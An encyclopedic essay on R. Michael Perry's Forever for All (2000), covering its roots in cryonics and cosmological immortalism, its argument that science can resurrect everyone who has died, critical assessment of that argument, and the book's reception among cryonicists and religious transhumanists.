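# R. Michael Perry's Forever for All (2000): argument, structure and reception

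## The book, its author and the two movements it tries to join

*Forever for All* (2000) is a long work of philosophy by R. Michael Perry, an American computer scientist who spent most of his career at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation. Perry argues that far-future science can bring back everyone who has ever died, including people whose bodies have left no trace, without God or any other supernatural power. He also urges readers to arrange for their own preservation at death. This seems unnecessary if everyone can be brought back anyway, but Perry expects people who are preserved to return far sooner than the rest.

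Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of reviving them later. Biostasis is a wider term for any method of halting the body's decay for possible revival, including chemical preservation. Immortalism is the view that science can and should abolish death. Perry traces the modern sense of that word to Alan Harrington's 1969 book *The Immortalist*, but his own glossary defines an immortalist more loosely, as anyone who holds that science can and should extend human life substantially. This definition includes people who expect very long lives but doubt that anyone can live for ever.

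### Perry's career and the editions of the book

Perry (1947–2026) earned a degree in mathematics from the University of Chicago in 1969 and then worked as a programmer until 1987. He also earned a doctorate in computer science from Colorado University in 1984, with a thesis on self-optimising machine intelligence. The Lifeboat Foundation's short profile, *Dr. R. Michael Perry*, gives these dates. He joined Alcor as a member in 1984, started volunteering there in 1987, and became a paid employee in 1989. He watched over the dewars, the insulated vessels that hold Alcor's frozen "patients", and wrote software to control their cooling.

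Perry was involved in the cryonics movement himself. In January 1988 police handcuffed him and five colleagues during a coroner's inquiry into the death of Dora Kent, whose head Alcor had frozen. They released the six some hours later, and a judge eventually found no evidence of foul play. Perry tells the story in the book's second chapter.

Although the book is openly atheist, Perry was comfortable among religious people. He was an ordained minister of the Society for Venturism, which pursues immortality through science. *In Memory of Mike Perry* (Cannon, 2026) also lists among his affiliations the Church of Perpetual Life and the Christian Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Perry called his outlook "Christian Atheist Universal Immortalism", according to *Mike Perry*, the Mormon Transhumanist Association's obituary. The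 Cryonics Society reports that a vehicle struck him on the evening of 14 April 2026 and that he died the next morning, aged 78. Alcor cryopreserved him and now keeps him in the patient facility he used to look after.

Universal Publishers published *Forever for All* in July 2000, and Perry later allowed a free PDF of more than 560 pages. One bookseller lists a revised edition from 2022, but the listing alone is weak evidence that it ever came out. On the book's undated web page, Perry says only that a revision "should appear soon", without describing any changes, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association names only the 2000 edition in its obituary.

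### From Lucretius to Fedorov

The idea that matter alone might bring back the dead is much older than cryonics. Perry finds an early version in Lucretius, the Roman poet of the first century BCE, who held that a person is an arrangement of atoms. Lucretius reasoned that the atoms that now compose us must often have fallen into the same arrangement before, and may do so again. He took no comfort from this, because the earlier person passes no memories to the later one, and without memory the return does not count as survival. Perry agrees that survival requires memory but disputes the prediction that the later person will lack it. Later in the book he sets out to show that copies with their memories intact are possible too.

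Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a librarian at the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow, turned the speculation into a programme. Under Newton's laws, anyone who could measure the positions and momenta of particles precisely enough could calculate their past motions, find out where each atom of a dead person belonged, and put it back. Children would resurrect their parents, who would help to resurrect the grandparents, and so on until everyone who had ever lived was alive again. This included the wicked, because Fedorov regarded an evil nature as a curable disease. He called the project the "common task" and expected it to unite humanity in peace.

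Fedorov was a devout Christian, but he insisted that people must resurrect the dead themselves, because the gifts God had given humanity would be superfluous if God did it for them. Perry models the moral outlook of his book on Fedorov's but removes God from it. This requires little change, since Fedorov had already assigned the work to people.

Fedorov's physics has held up less well. He seems to have overlooked that the same atoms have belonged to different people at different times. Perry thinks this problem is easy to fix, because any atom of the right kind will do. The more serious problem is that most physicists now deny that measurement can recover arbitrary facts about the past, so anyone who still wants to raise all the dead needs different physics.

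### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed the most elaborate replacement in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He is the main figure in what Perry calls the cosmological camp, whose members expect resurrection in the remote future and think people can do little about it today.

Tipler's Omega Point theory requires space to be closed, which means finite in volume, and its expansion to stop one day and reverse, so that everything falls together into a final state, the Omega Point. Well before then, intelligent life must have spread through the whole of space and learned to steer the collapse. If the universe shrinks faster in one direction than in another, radiation becomes hotter along one axis than along the others, and life can draw power from the difference, as an engine does. The available energy grows without limit as the end approaches, so computation can also speed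 up without limit, and infinitely many steps fit into the finite time remaining. Minds running on computers would therefore never experience an end.

In Tipler's theory, the dead return as programs on the same computers. In the kind of collapse he describes, light from every past event reaches the final state, so the last civilisations could gather a great deal of information about earlier people. Where records were missing, they could run every possible variant of a human life, which would include the lives people actually led.

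Tipler's theory requires the universe to collapse, and the evidence has gone against that. In 1998 astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Perry's notes to his chapter on immortality already cite news reports of that work. Acceleration has since become part of standard cosmology, in which the universe does not collapse. Nobody knows what drives the acceleration, so a later reversal can't be ruled out entirely.

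The cosmologists who wrote about immortality also disagreed with one another. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson published a model of eternal life in an open universe, which expands for ever. In his model, living things survive by thinking more and more slowly as the cosmos cools. Tipler criticised the model and offered a proof that eternal life needs a closed universe. Michael Price questioned that proof when he reviewed Tipler's book in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*. A reader of the late 1990s who wanted a scientific hope of resurrection would have had to choose between theories that required opposite kinds of universe.

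### Ettinger and the cryonics movement

The other movement planned for the nearer future. At twelve, Robert Ettinger, who grew up around Detroit, read a magazine story about a professor whose chilled corpse orbits the Earth until aliens revive it millions of years later. In 1948, after a long recovery from a war wound, he published his own story, in which the hero arranges to be frozen and humans revive him. Ettinger thought the plan would work in reality and waited for better-qualified scientists to take it up.

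When others did not promote cryonics, Robert Ettinger sent a summary of the idea to a few hundred people listed in *Who's Who* in 1960. Few replied. His book *The Prospect of Immortality*, drafted in 1962 and commercially published in 1964, reached many more people. Evan Cooper had arrived at the same idea independently, and in 1963 he became president of the first society to promote it.

The argument for freezing people does not depend on any view about the end of the universe. When doctors pronounce a person dead, the brain may still hold most of its structure. If cold stops further decay, the patient can wait until someone knows how to repair the damage and cure the original illness. A team in California carried out the first true suspension in January 1967, on James Bedford, who is still frozen. The group behind it later ran short of money, and nine of its patients thawed. Alcor, founded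 in 1972, came to require secure funding in advance so that no patient depended on relatives continuing to pay.

According to Perry, cryonics organisations had preserved about a hundred people by 2000, about four-fifths of whom were still frozen, and some seven hundred more had signed up. In *Historical Steps Toward the Scientific Conquest of Death*, an article adapted from the book's second chapter, Perry (2003) puts the number of members at about a thousand. He adds that in 2000 Alcor introduced vitrification, which cools tissue into a glass-like solid and greatly reduces the damage from freezing, so the book's account of cryonics as freezing was already becoming outdated the year it was published.

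### A system for more than one universe

Perry sorts immortalists by whether they advocate preservation at death and whether they think a person can return after the complete destruction of the brain. He guesses that most cryonicists advocate preservation but don't believe in such a return, so they see preservation as the only chance anyone has. Tipler and Fedorov, who died long before cryonics existed, take the opposite position on both questions. Perry advocates preservation and also thinks a person can return without it.

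Ettinger also says he believes that the details of the past are in principle recoverable. This somewhat weakens Perry's picture of two movements that developed almost independently, since the founder of one already shared the central hope of the other. The cryonicists lacked a worked-out philosophy that included both beliefs, and Perry complains that earlier immortalist writing was a "disorganized hodgepodge".

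Perry admired Tipler's cosmology and borrowed from it, but he did not want to build his philosophy on it. He thought it hazardous to try to do so much at once when so much of the physics was uncertain, and he wanted a scenario that could come true "in more than one version of reality". He therefore argues from two general premises, which he calls the UI assumptions: Unboundedness, that all possible finite histories actually happen somewhere in the whole of existence, and Interchangeability, that a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person.

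Perry's caution about cosmology has served him well, because his argument survived when the evidence turned against the collapsing universe that Tipler's theory required. The caution also made his argument harder to test. Astronomers could test for a collapse, but it is much harder to say what observation would count against Unboundedness. Perry concedes that he offers no testable theory of the whole and asks readers to treat his premises as working hypotheses.

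Perry excludes supernatural help, by which he means anything science could not explain even in principle, and paranormal help, a broader class of unverified claims that includes clairvoyance and visits by aliens. He also excludes backward time travel as too unlikely to rely on. He rejects the view, a consolation to many secular people, that a person survives through children, works or reputation, and also the idea of survival through some essence that carries no memory of an earlier life. For Perry, survival requires a functioning individual who has authentic recollections of the earlier person and identifies with that person. Immortality in this sense allows for death, provided that every death is temporary.

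### The plan of the book

Perry lays the groundwork in the first four of his eighteen chapters. Chapter 1, "Heaven by Design", presents death as a problem for science and technology, and chapter 2, "A Brief History of Immortalism", traces the history of immortalist thought. In chapter 3, "A Matter of Attitude", he asks why so few people want cryonics. He draws his answer from terror management theory, a proposal in social psychology that people protect themselves from the fear of death by upholding their culture's values.

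In one experiment he cites, students who disapproved of prostitution set a higher bail for an imaginary prostitute after answering questions about death than after questions about television. Questions about exams had no such effect. Perry concludes that people who dismiss cryonics are defending their culture in the same way. But the experiment did not concern cryonics, and he bases that step largely on his own encounters with doubters. His explanation also makes it rather easy to discount a sceptic's reasons without answering them, although he does answer several.

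In Chapter 4, "A Philosophical System", Perry names his philosophy Yuai. He derives the word from "Universal Immortalism", from the initials of the UI assumptions, and from Japanese syllables for friendship and love. He also introduces functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what its processes do, regardless of what matter carries them out.

The next four chapters contain the core of the theoretical case. Perry reviews the scientific background, especially quantum mechanics, in chapter 5, then discusses Unboundedness in chapter 6 and Interchangeability in chapter 7. Chapter 8 treats persons as digital phenomena, comparable to programs that could run on more than one machine.

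Chapters 9 to 14 apply these ideas. Perry begins with nanotechnology, the controlled manipulation of matter at the atomic scale, which he expects will make it possible to repair frozen patients. He then turns to theology, where he rejects the traditional God, and to the eventual victory of good over evil. The last three chapters cover, in turn, resurrection, the case for biostasis, and immortality, and the final chapter also discusses the fate of the universe.

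In chapters 15 to 17, Perry sets out the last three parts of his system: a Philosophy of Assurance about what people may hope for, a Philosophy of Aspiration about what they should want to become, and a Philosophy of Action about what they should do now.

Chapter 18, "The World at Large and the Future", puts the hopes of both movements on a single timeline. Perry cites estimates he considers thoughtful that frozen patients will be revived in 30 to 150 years. He expects that conquering ageing will begin a transhuman period, which will last a few generations at most and may end with uploading, the transfer of minds to computers. Uploaded people might think a million times faster than people do now. The dead who were not preserved would probably have to wait far longer, perhaps billions of years, until these descendants of humanity turn to bringing them back.

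## The argument that everyone who has died can be resurrected

Perry argues that universal resurrection, the eventual return of everyone who has died, is possible because future people can recreate the lost information about the dead without recovering it. He accepts that decay and fire destroy most of what made a dead person who they were, probably for good, and he gives up Fedorov's hope of tracing the atoms of the dead back through time.

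He develops the case over several chapters and never sets it out as a proof. In numbered steps, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A person is a process, comparable to a running program, and a finite description can capture that process.
2. Anything that runs the same process is the same person, whatever its material and however it came to exist (Interchangeability).
3. All possible finite histories actually happen somewhere (Unboundedness).
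4. For anyone who has died, some possible histories contain a later replica of that person, or a more developed version. By step 3, those histories happen.
5. By step 2, the replica is the person who died.
6. Replicas will mostly come from advanced beings who make them on purpose and wish them well, because accidental replicas are far less likely.
7. Any finite life could have gone on longer, so a person who returns need never reach a last moment.

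Perry treats both premises as working hypotheses. Unboundedness is a claim about the physical world, so evidence can bear on it, but he calls interchangeability "a point of view", and no experiment could refute it. Steps 6 and 7 also need support beyond these two premises.

### Connectedness without continuity

Perry compares a life to a film in which each frame is the person at one moment. Whether someone survives depends on whether an earlier frame and a later one belong to the same film. He rejects the idea that a soul links the frames, so the link must consist of ordinary facts about bodies and minds.

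Perry considers two psychological links between an earlier and a later person. Connectedness means that the later person shares the earlier one's memories and character. Continuity means that a chain of small changes leads from one to the other. He distinguishes them with a case borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which future surgeons gradually turn Parfit into an exact copy of Greta Garbo. Every change is small, so there is continuity, but the woman at the end remembers nothing of Parfit's life. Perry concludes that she is not Parfit, and that continuity without connectedness is not enough for survival.

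Perry then considers the reverse case, in which an exact copy of a dead person comes into being by chance, with no causal link to the original. The copy has full connectedness with the original but no continuity, and Perry counts this as survival. In his view, who someone is depends on the parts that make them up now and how those parts work, not on how those parts came to be there. He acknowledges that Parfit and the philosopher Max More require continuity as well.

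To support this, Perry points out that the body constantly exchanges matter with its environment, so a patient who wakes after many years in a coma has an almost entirely new body. He also imagines technicians who take a preserved patient apart and rebuild the same structure from new atoms years later. Most people would probably accept that the coma patient is the same person, and many would accept that the rebuilt patient is too. In both cases, though, the earlier person helps to cause the later one. The chance replica has no such causal connection, so these examples only partly support the argument.

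For the rest, Perry relies on the claim that evidence cannot settle the matter. He cites the "day-person" hypothesis, taken from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that a new person wakes in your body every morning with yesterday's memories. No observation contradicts this, yet hardly anyone believes it. If we already choose a notion of survival that allows for sleep, he thinks we may choose one that allows for death. He wants the strongest notion that would still let everyone return, because otherwise the world would contain wrongs that nobody could put right. He is open about this motive, but it is only a reason to hope that chance replicas count as survival, which may not satisfy someone who fears death.

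### Persons as programs

Perry bases Interchangeability on functionalism. If processes alone define a mind, many different physical states could produce the same mental state, much as different computers can run the same program. The main materialist rival is the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that mental states are physical states of a particular brain. On that theory, two brains with identical thoughts would be two people. Perry finds this too restrictive and sees no compelling reason to accept it.

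Perry's argument also requires persons to be finite, so that somebody could in principle write down a complete description of one. He bases this on quantum mechanics, in which a system with limited volume and energy can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states and moves between them in jumps. Using limits from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, he puts the maximum for a human body at about 10 to the power of 10⁴⁵ states, with at most about 4 × 10⁵³ changes of state per second. The real figures are probably much smaller. Even at the maximum, a finite string of ones and zeros could describe any person who ever lived, and someone could in principle guess that string.

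Perry goes further and argues that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He suggests that a robot that looks for an electrical socket when its battery runs low may already have rudimentary feelings. Many readers will find this harder to accept than the rest, but the resurrection argument doesn't depend on it. If consciousness required a biological brain, future people could build one atom by atom from the description.

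### Two copies at once

Under Interchangeability, two bodies with exactly the same conscious experience are one person in two places. Perry compares them to two radios playing the same broadcast. If you tell both copies that one of them is wearing a red hat and the other a blue one, they can remain one person, but they become two once each learns the colour of its own hat.

Perry borrows a precedent in physics from Tipler. If you open a channel between two containers of different gases, the mixing releases usable energy. If both containers hold the same gas at equal temperature and pressure, the mixing releases none, and calculations give this result only if swapping two identical molecules counts as no change. But two human brains will practically never share an exact quantum state, so the precedent shows only that things that look separate sometimes count as the same in physics. Perry admits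 that his principle for persons goes further.

The standard objection to copying is about what happens when the copies diverge. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known version in the 1950s. If two living men both had the memories of Guy Fawkes, they could not both be Fawkes, because they would then be the same man. Williams concluded that matching memories aren't enough for identity, even when there is only one claimant.

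Perry replies that one person has split into two. Each is a "continuer", a later and more developed version of the original, and neither is strictly identical to him. Perry returned to the problem in *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival* (2019), where he points out that we already relate to our own past in this way. Someone who watched football this afternoon might have walked in the park instead, and either version would have continued the person who existed this morning. This avoids the contradiction, but it means giving up the idea that a person has only one future.

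The long title refers to cases where several theories fit all possible evidence equally well. Perry proposes choosing the theory with the best consequences in such cases, which for him means accepting that a person survives unless some reasonable test could show otherwise. A sceptic could reverse the rule and deny survival until a test confirms it, and the evidence would fit that equally well.

Antony Flew, a materialist philosopher, denied that a replica could be the original person. He argued that punishing a replica on Judgment Day for what the dead man did would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for the other's crime. Perry answers that twins are far too different to count as replicas. He adds that courts already try people for crimes they committed decades earlier, when their bodies consisted of largely different matter. The point about twins is fair, but the comparison with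 trials is weaker, because an unbroken life connects the defendant to the crime and Flew's replica has no such connection.

Critics also say that memory is a poor test of identity because people forget things and remember things that never happened. Perry concedes the difficulty, but he expects remembering to outweigh forgetting and accurate memories to outweigh false ones over an endless life, so lapses need not destroy the person.

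### What Unboundedness claims

Perry counts a history as possible if its probability under quantum mechanics is above zero, and he holds that every possible history happens somewhere. On this view, Napoleon won at Waterloo in some histories, but in none did he prove that 1 is greater than 2 or break the laws of quantum mechanics. Perry accepts that water somewhere freezes in the summer sun because its molecules happen to slow down together, and that the dead somewhere reassemble through the random motion of atoms. He gives such events almost no weight because they are so unlikely.

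The visible universe is much too small to contain every possible history. Perry imagines a gallery of every possible black-and-white picture of 1,024 by 1,024 dots, with 256 shades of grey. The number of pictures has more than 2.5 million digits, while Bekenstein's estimate of the information the visible universe can hold, about 10¹²² bits, has only 123 digits. So if every possible history happens, almost all of them must happen somewhere we cannot see.

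The philosopher David Lewis's modal realism holds that every possible world is real. Perry agrees that possible histories are real, but objects that if "possible" just means "real somewhere", the claim is true by definition and doesn't tell us what is possible. So he uses physics to decide what is possible, and then separately claims that all of it happens. Lewis also includes worlds with quite different laws of nature. The two differ most over persons. Lewis thinks the person like you in another world is only your counterpart, but Perry's argument requires an exact copy of you to be you.

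Robert Nozick's principle of fecundity, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), is that all possibilities are realised. Nozick used it to address why there is something rather than nothing. If every possibility is realised, nobody has to explain why one was favoured over the others. Perry argues similarly when he asks what could select the things that happen and forbid the rest. But his principle is narrower than Nozick's, because it is limited to finite histories and known physics. A simple possible answer to Perry's question is that one outcome happens by chance and the others don't happen.

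### Many-worlds and the alternatives

Perry's best support for Unboundedness is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the American physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957. When a photon, a particle of light, hits a half-silvered mirror, it is equally likely to bounce off or pass through, and nobody can predict which. The wave function that describes the photon includes both outcomes. On the older Copenhagen interpretation, observation makes the wave function collapse to one outcome at random. Everett dropped the collapse, so both outcomes occur and the observer splits into two, each of whom sees a different outcome.

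Perry thinks many-worlds fits better with relativity, which rules out influences that travel faster than light. He uses the example of a 1982 experiment on paired photons by Alain Aspect's group in Paris. When the two detectors are 30 degrees out of line, their results disagree 25 per cent of the time. If the photons carried fixed instructions, doubling the angle to 60 degrees could at most double the disagreement, to 50 per cent, but the measured figure is 75 per cent. In a single world, this looks as though one measurement instantly affects the other. Under many-worlds, both results occur at each detector, and the versions pair up as the splitting spreads, which it does no faster than light.

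He also cites an experiment in which physicists tagged photons to show which of two paths each had taken. The tags destroyed the striped interference pattern that untagged photons produce, and erasing the tags in flight brought it back. Perry calls this a tentative vindication of many-worlds, because a collapse should have been permanent. He admits that a defender of the Copenhagen interpretation can say that no observation had yet taken place. The ordinary mathematics of quantum mechanics predicts the result on either interpretation, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one. The same is true of quantum computers, which Perry also hoped would support many-worlds.

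Perry lists Richard Feynman, Stephen Hawking and Steven Weinberg as endorsers of the theory, but he overstates its support by calling all three Nobel winners. Hawking never won the prize. Perry does recognise that Copenhagen was more popular among physicists in general. It was still ahead in 2025, when *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers and found that 36 per cent favoured Copenhagen and 15 per cent favoured many-worlds.

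Perry does not want his whole argument to depend on Everett's many-worlds interpretation, and he allows for interpretations with only one world, including ones in which hidden variables determine each outcome. Unboundedness might still be true under these interpretations. If space contains infinitely many places where a planet like ours has roughly the same chance of forming, every variation should occur somewhere. Other universes might form from collapsing black holes, or reality might be finite but keep growing.

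Perry also argues from our own existence. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and the chemistry of life depends on this difference. Nobody has explained the ratio, but our luck would be less surprising if there were many universes with different particles. This is a reason to believe in many universes, but a large, limited collection would explain our luck as well as one containing every possible history.

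Perry rates many-worlds as a toss-up, and Unboundedness as another toss-up if many-worlds is false. Taken literally, these odds make Unboundedness 75 per cent likely (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). He doesn't calculate this figure and says only that Unboundedness has "a good, fighting chance". Both inputs are guesses, so the result doesn't mean much.

### Filling in the missing facts

Perry raises a further problem with guessing a person's description. Vastly more people are possible than have lived on Earth, so almost everyone created by guesswork would seem to be a new person with invented memories, and would have good reason to think so. Perry answers that under Unboundedness nobody is invented, because every possible person has lived somewhere.

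He later turned this into a procedure called parallel recreation, first in a 2013 essay and then in the 2019 article. Future people would collect every surviving record and fill the gaps with random choices that fit the records. They would recreate a whole population together, so that people's memories agreed with one another. He estimates that an object nine miles wide could store the information for everyone who ever lived in one version of history. In a talk on the idea, *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, Perry says he would especially like to bring back his parents.

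An example adapted from Perry's story of two friends, Alice and Bob, shows how this is meant to work. The numbers are illustrative, and a real case would involve far more missing information. Alice dies and nobody preserves her. Everything about her can be established from surviving records except ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether she secretly disliked her job. That leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible pasts. Assume that all of them are equally likely and that Bob doesn't know any of the ten answers.

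Much later, Bob tosses a coin for each fact and has a replica of Alice made to match. Whether he has brought Alice back depends on which view of history and identity is right:

| View | Is the replica Alice? |
|---|---|
| There is one past, and only the original can be Alice | Never, even if all ten guesses are right |
| There is one past, and an exact copy is Alice | With a chance of 1 in 1,024 |
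| All 1,024 pasts are real, and an exact copy is Alice | Always |

Perry takes the view in the bottom row. By Unboundedness, each of the 1,024 Alices lived and died in some world. Bob's experience is the same in all of those worlds, so by Interchangeability he is one person spread across them. When he tosses the coins, every combination comes up somewhere, and each Alice returns in about one world in 1,024. Every version of Alice then has Bob as a friend again, as she did before she died.

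An imaginary critic in the article objects that Bob has only a fantasy version of Alice, or at best one who lived in another world. Perry replies that losing information makes the past ambiguous. Once the ten facts are lost, none of the 1,024 pasts is more real for Bob than the others.

This is the most doubtful step. The physicists left no trace of the photon's path when they erased its tag, but after Alice's brain decays, the worlds that held different Alices still differ in the positions of countless atoms, even if nobody could ever read the difference. Perry himself says large systems almost never merge again after they split. So the ambiguity can exist only in what he calls observer reality, the world as Bob experiences it. Someone who doesn't accept that Bob is a single person across all those worlds will say that one particular Alice lived in this world, and that Bob has probably created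 someone else.

The proposal is more convincing from Alice's point of view. If an exact copy is the same person, each Alice is resurrected somewhere, even if the past is ambiguous. The ambiguity matters mainly to Bob, who wants to know that the woman in front of him is the friend he lost.

The example also depends on the odds. Suppose each answer had been 90 per cent likely to be yes. The past in which all ten are yes would then have a weight of about 35 per cent, and the one in which all ten are no a weight of one in ten billion. Fair coins would bring back both Alices equally often, so Bob would have to weight his guesses to match the odds. Enough people across the different worlds must also choose to do the work.

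The argument also requires that the information really be lost. If someone found a letter that settled one of the ten facts, only 512 pasts would still fit the evidence, and half of the replicas would contradict it. For this reason, Perry suggests that a resurrection project might wait for centuries or millennia, in case distant civilisations had observed the Earth and kept records.

### Bad returns and endless lives

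If every possible history happens, some of the dead return to misery, because some replicas have cruel or careless makers. David Lewis raised a closely related worry about many-worlds in a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?". He argued that if there is always a branch in which you survive, you should expect to go on living, but mostly with injuries that get steadily worse.

The lecture came a year after the book, but Perry had already written about related points. He gives unlikely histories little weight, and he expects people who live for a very long time to become kinder, partly out of self-interest, because they will keep meeting one another. He admits there is no guarantee that all will go well for those who return, "especially at first", but thinks any disadvantage will shrink with time. This addresses only how common bad returns are, and it depends on his optimism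 about the future. Nothing in the UI assumptions makes kind resurrectors more common than cruel ones, and even if kind ones are more common, some versions of every person will suffer.

The move from resurrection to immortality has a different gap, because Unboundedness covers only finite histories. In his talk, Perry mentions the objection that there may not be enough worlds to contain every infinite history, and answers that he needs only finite ones. Finite histories are enough to bring someone back for a thousand years, or a billion, but it doesn't follow that anyone lives for ever, just as there is always a larger whole number but no whole number is infinite.

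Perry tries to close the gap by assuming that finite histories have no maximum length. If so, every life that ends has a longer version somewhere, and the person in the longer version is a continuer of the one who died. Since he allows that an immortal person can die temporarily, an endless series of such continuations might count as immortality. But he would still have to show that the continuations don't become so rare that, for practical purposes, the person has gone.

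A mind of fixed size has a finite number of states, so over an infinite time it would eventually repeat itself. To keep gaining new memories, it would have to keep growing. Perry accepts that immortality requires a reality that is at least potentially infinite, but the physics he cites does not establish that ours is.

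## How cryonicists, transhumanists and critics received the book

*Forever for All* had few readers, and most of the people who wrote about it knew Perry or shared his aims. The longest discussion is by a colleague of his. No independent scholarly review has turned up, either from philosophers or from anthropologists who study cryonics. On Goodreads, the book has eight ratings and no written reviews.

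### Lemler's review

Alcor (2001) ran a two-page review by Jerry Lemler in the second-quarter issue of its magazine. Lemler, a psychiatrist by training, was Alcor's medical director. Perry had interviewed him for the magazine shortly before, as Grigg (2001) mentions in an admiring post, *I have read the latest issue of Cryonics magazine*. Perry also wrote three pieces for the issue that carried the review.

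Lemler begins by warning that the book is not for everyone, because he thinks readers need to know some cosmology, quantum mechanics, molecular engineering, advanced computer science, metaphysics and theology before they start. This is a little unfair to Perry, who spends a whole chapter on the scientific background. Lemler calls the book "a genuine treasure" for readers who can manage its more than 600 pages.

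Most of the review summarises the book, with long quotations. Lemler calls Perry "the optimist's optimist" and enjoys the promise that animals will return too, joking that Schrödinger may look forward to seeing his cat again. He quotes Perry's answer to people who doubt that an advanced civilisation would bother to revive anyone from our time. Perry points out that the Smithsonian still looks after the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which he thinks interests us largely because later aircraft have improved on it so much. Lemler also likes the book's defence of self-interest, which he compares to the outlook of Ayn Rand's fictional architect Howard Roark.

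Lemler defines Unboundedness and tells Alcor's members that many-worlds allows for everyone's resurrection, but he never mentions Interchangeability, the premise about identity on which that claim depends. Without that premise, many-worlds provides only people who resemble the dead. He also quotes Perry's remark that a person could survive as a computer program, without asking whether the program would be the same person.

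Lemler argues that Perry should be trusted because he had been right before. In 1989 Perry responded in Alcor's magazine to an article by the physician Steven Harris on whether cryonics would work. Perry allowed twenty years for the development of vitrification. Lemler points out that it took only eleven, and for this he calls Perry "a sibyl of exactitude".

The praise is excessive. Perry had said he was relying on gut feelings, and he chose twenty years as a reasonable period over which to estimate several probabilities, including the chance that anyone would develop vitrification (cooling tissue without forming ice) at all. He also thought vitrification would probably lead to substantial growth in cryonics, and possibly to a mass conversion of society, but in the same issue as the review he writes that the freezing idea still has few takers. A good guess about when vitrification would be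 developed is also no evidence that every possible history happens.

Lemler ends by saying that Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and a few other works cover the practical details, but that *Forever for All* is "The Word". He tells readers to buy it, read it and pass it on. Lemler was a senior colleague of Perry's, and his review shows how highly he thought of Perry, but he doesn't test the book's argument.

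### Other cryonicists and the mailing lists

In the same issue of Alcor's magazine, Perry surveyed books by more than twenty cryonicists and put himself last. Many of the others had written practical books or novels. Fred and Linda Chamberlain, who founded Alcor, had written a technical manual on preserving patients. Alcor's handbook, by Brian Wowk and Michael Darwin, presents cryonics as a kind of ambulance to the future for people doctors should not yet consider dead.

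The book in the survey closest to Perry's is Klaus Reinhard's *Wie der Mensch den Tod besiegt* ("How Man Conquers Death"), published in German in 1987. Reinhard advocated cryonics but also suggested that if a preservation went badly, future people could combine the remains with any records that had survived elsewhere. This would let them rebuild the person more accurately, either in software or in a newly cloned body. Perry goes further, because he thinks people can return even when nearly all the information has been lost.

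Some cryonicists did not want speculative topics discussed on the movement's main forum, the mailing list CryoNet. Charles Platt, a journalist and novelist who had run a cryonics organisation, complained about talk of uploading and other speculative possibilities there, and wanted the list to deal with matters more directly relevant to preservation. Perry found this ironic, since Platt's own novel *The Silicon Man* is about people who live on as software. *Forever for All*, a book about parallel universes and the return of people who were never frozen, is an obvious example of what Platt wanted to keep off the list, though he was not attacking the book itself.

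Other cryonicists objected to the idea that an exact copy of a person is that person. Ettinger, one of the doubters, would have been a natural critic of the book, but no reply from him has been found.

One reader recommended the book on the Extropians list, a transhumanist forum. A participant had questioned whether anyone's pattern "deserves" to be preserved, and others took this as a charge of vanity. In *Re: Living Forever*, Spudboy100 (2001), who signed himself Mitch, answered that he was looking for a rational source of hope, not an ego trip. He offered Perry's book as an example, saying it contained little narcissism and a lot of altruism.

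Mitch got Perry's first initial wrong and didn't mention copies or identity, but he shared Perry's reluctance to rely on a single cosmology. He wrote that Tipler and Dyson might both be wrong, in which case one of several other physicists might be right.

The Cryonics Society has since called the book "perhaps the strongest philosophical and ethical defense of cryonics". This praise is odd because the book argues that people who refuse cryonics will also come back to life. It makes more sense if cryonicists valued the book mainly for its advice about what to do now.

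Perry probably had more readers within the movement as a historian than as a philosopher. His column "For the Record" ran in Alcor's magazine from November 1990 until his death, and the Cryonics Society describes him as the movement's unofficial chronicler. The philosopher Max More went through the magazine's back issues up to 2009 and collected more than fifty of Perry's historical essays, but only fifteen on other subjects.

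### Terasem and the religious transhumanists

Perry found more receptive audiences among people who wanted transhumanism to fill some of the roles of a religion. He cofounded the Society for Universal Immortalism and was its president. "Universal immortalism" is his term for the doctrine he develops in the book, that science can overcome death and that everyone should eventually benefit.

In December 2008 Perry lectured to Terasem, a transhumanist movement interested in preserving minds digitally, at a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons". The published version is Perry (2009), which Terasem's journal described as a discussion of issues from *Forever for All*. The lecture begins with the legal position of cryonics patients. Cryonicists regard preservation as a medical procedure, but the law treats it as a way of disposing of a dead body.

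Perry illustrated the conflict with a patient who has a brain tumour. The patient would want to be preserved before the tumour destroys the brain, but a cryonics organisation that agreed to start early would be committing murder. If the patient dies by suicide, the authorities will normally order an autopsy, which badly damages the brain. Perry also worried that courts might require brain death before anyone could be declared dead. In most places, a person could be declared dead once heartbeat and breathing had stopped, which let the cryonics team begin sooner. He admitted that he had no easy answer except to change the law.

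Perry gave his more religious talks to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. The person who introduced one of them, *Christian Atheist Universal Immortalism* (Perry 2012), told the audience that cryonics features prominently in the book "even though it may not be strictly necessary". This remark describes quite well the book's central tension, which Lemler's review had passed over.

Perry warned the audience that his philosophy probably wouldn't appeal to everyone. He started from Christian atheism, which keeps the Christian ethic of brotherly love but does without a personal God. He thought this was a good beginning but complained that it was still "deathist", because it accepts that life ends after a few decades. He had once expected Christian atheists to be excited by cryonics, but found they usually weren't interested.

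He added to their ethic the scientific conquest of death and universalism, the doctrine that everyone is saved in the end. He took "everyone" to mean all sentient beings, including cats, dogs and "the fleas that bite them". He also pointed out that Jesus told his followers to raise the dead and did not tell them to leave it to a higher power. An atheist could therefore present the book's project as obedience to a Christian command.

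When someone asked how this fitted with Tipler's ideas, Perry said the two were fairly consistent, though Tipler had never shown any interest in cryonics.

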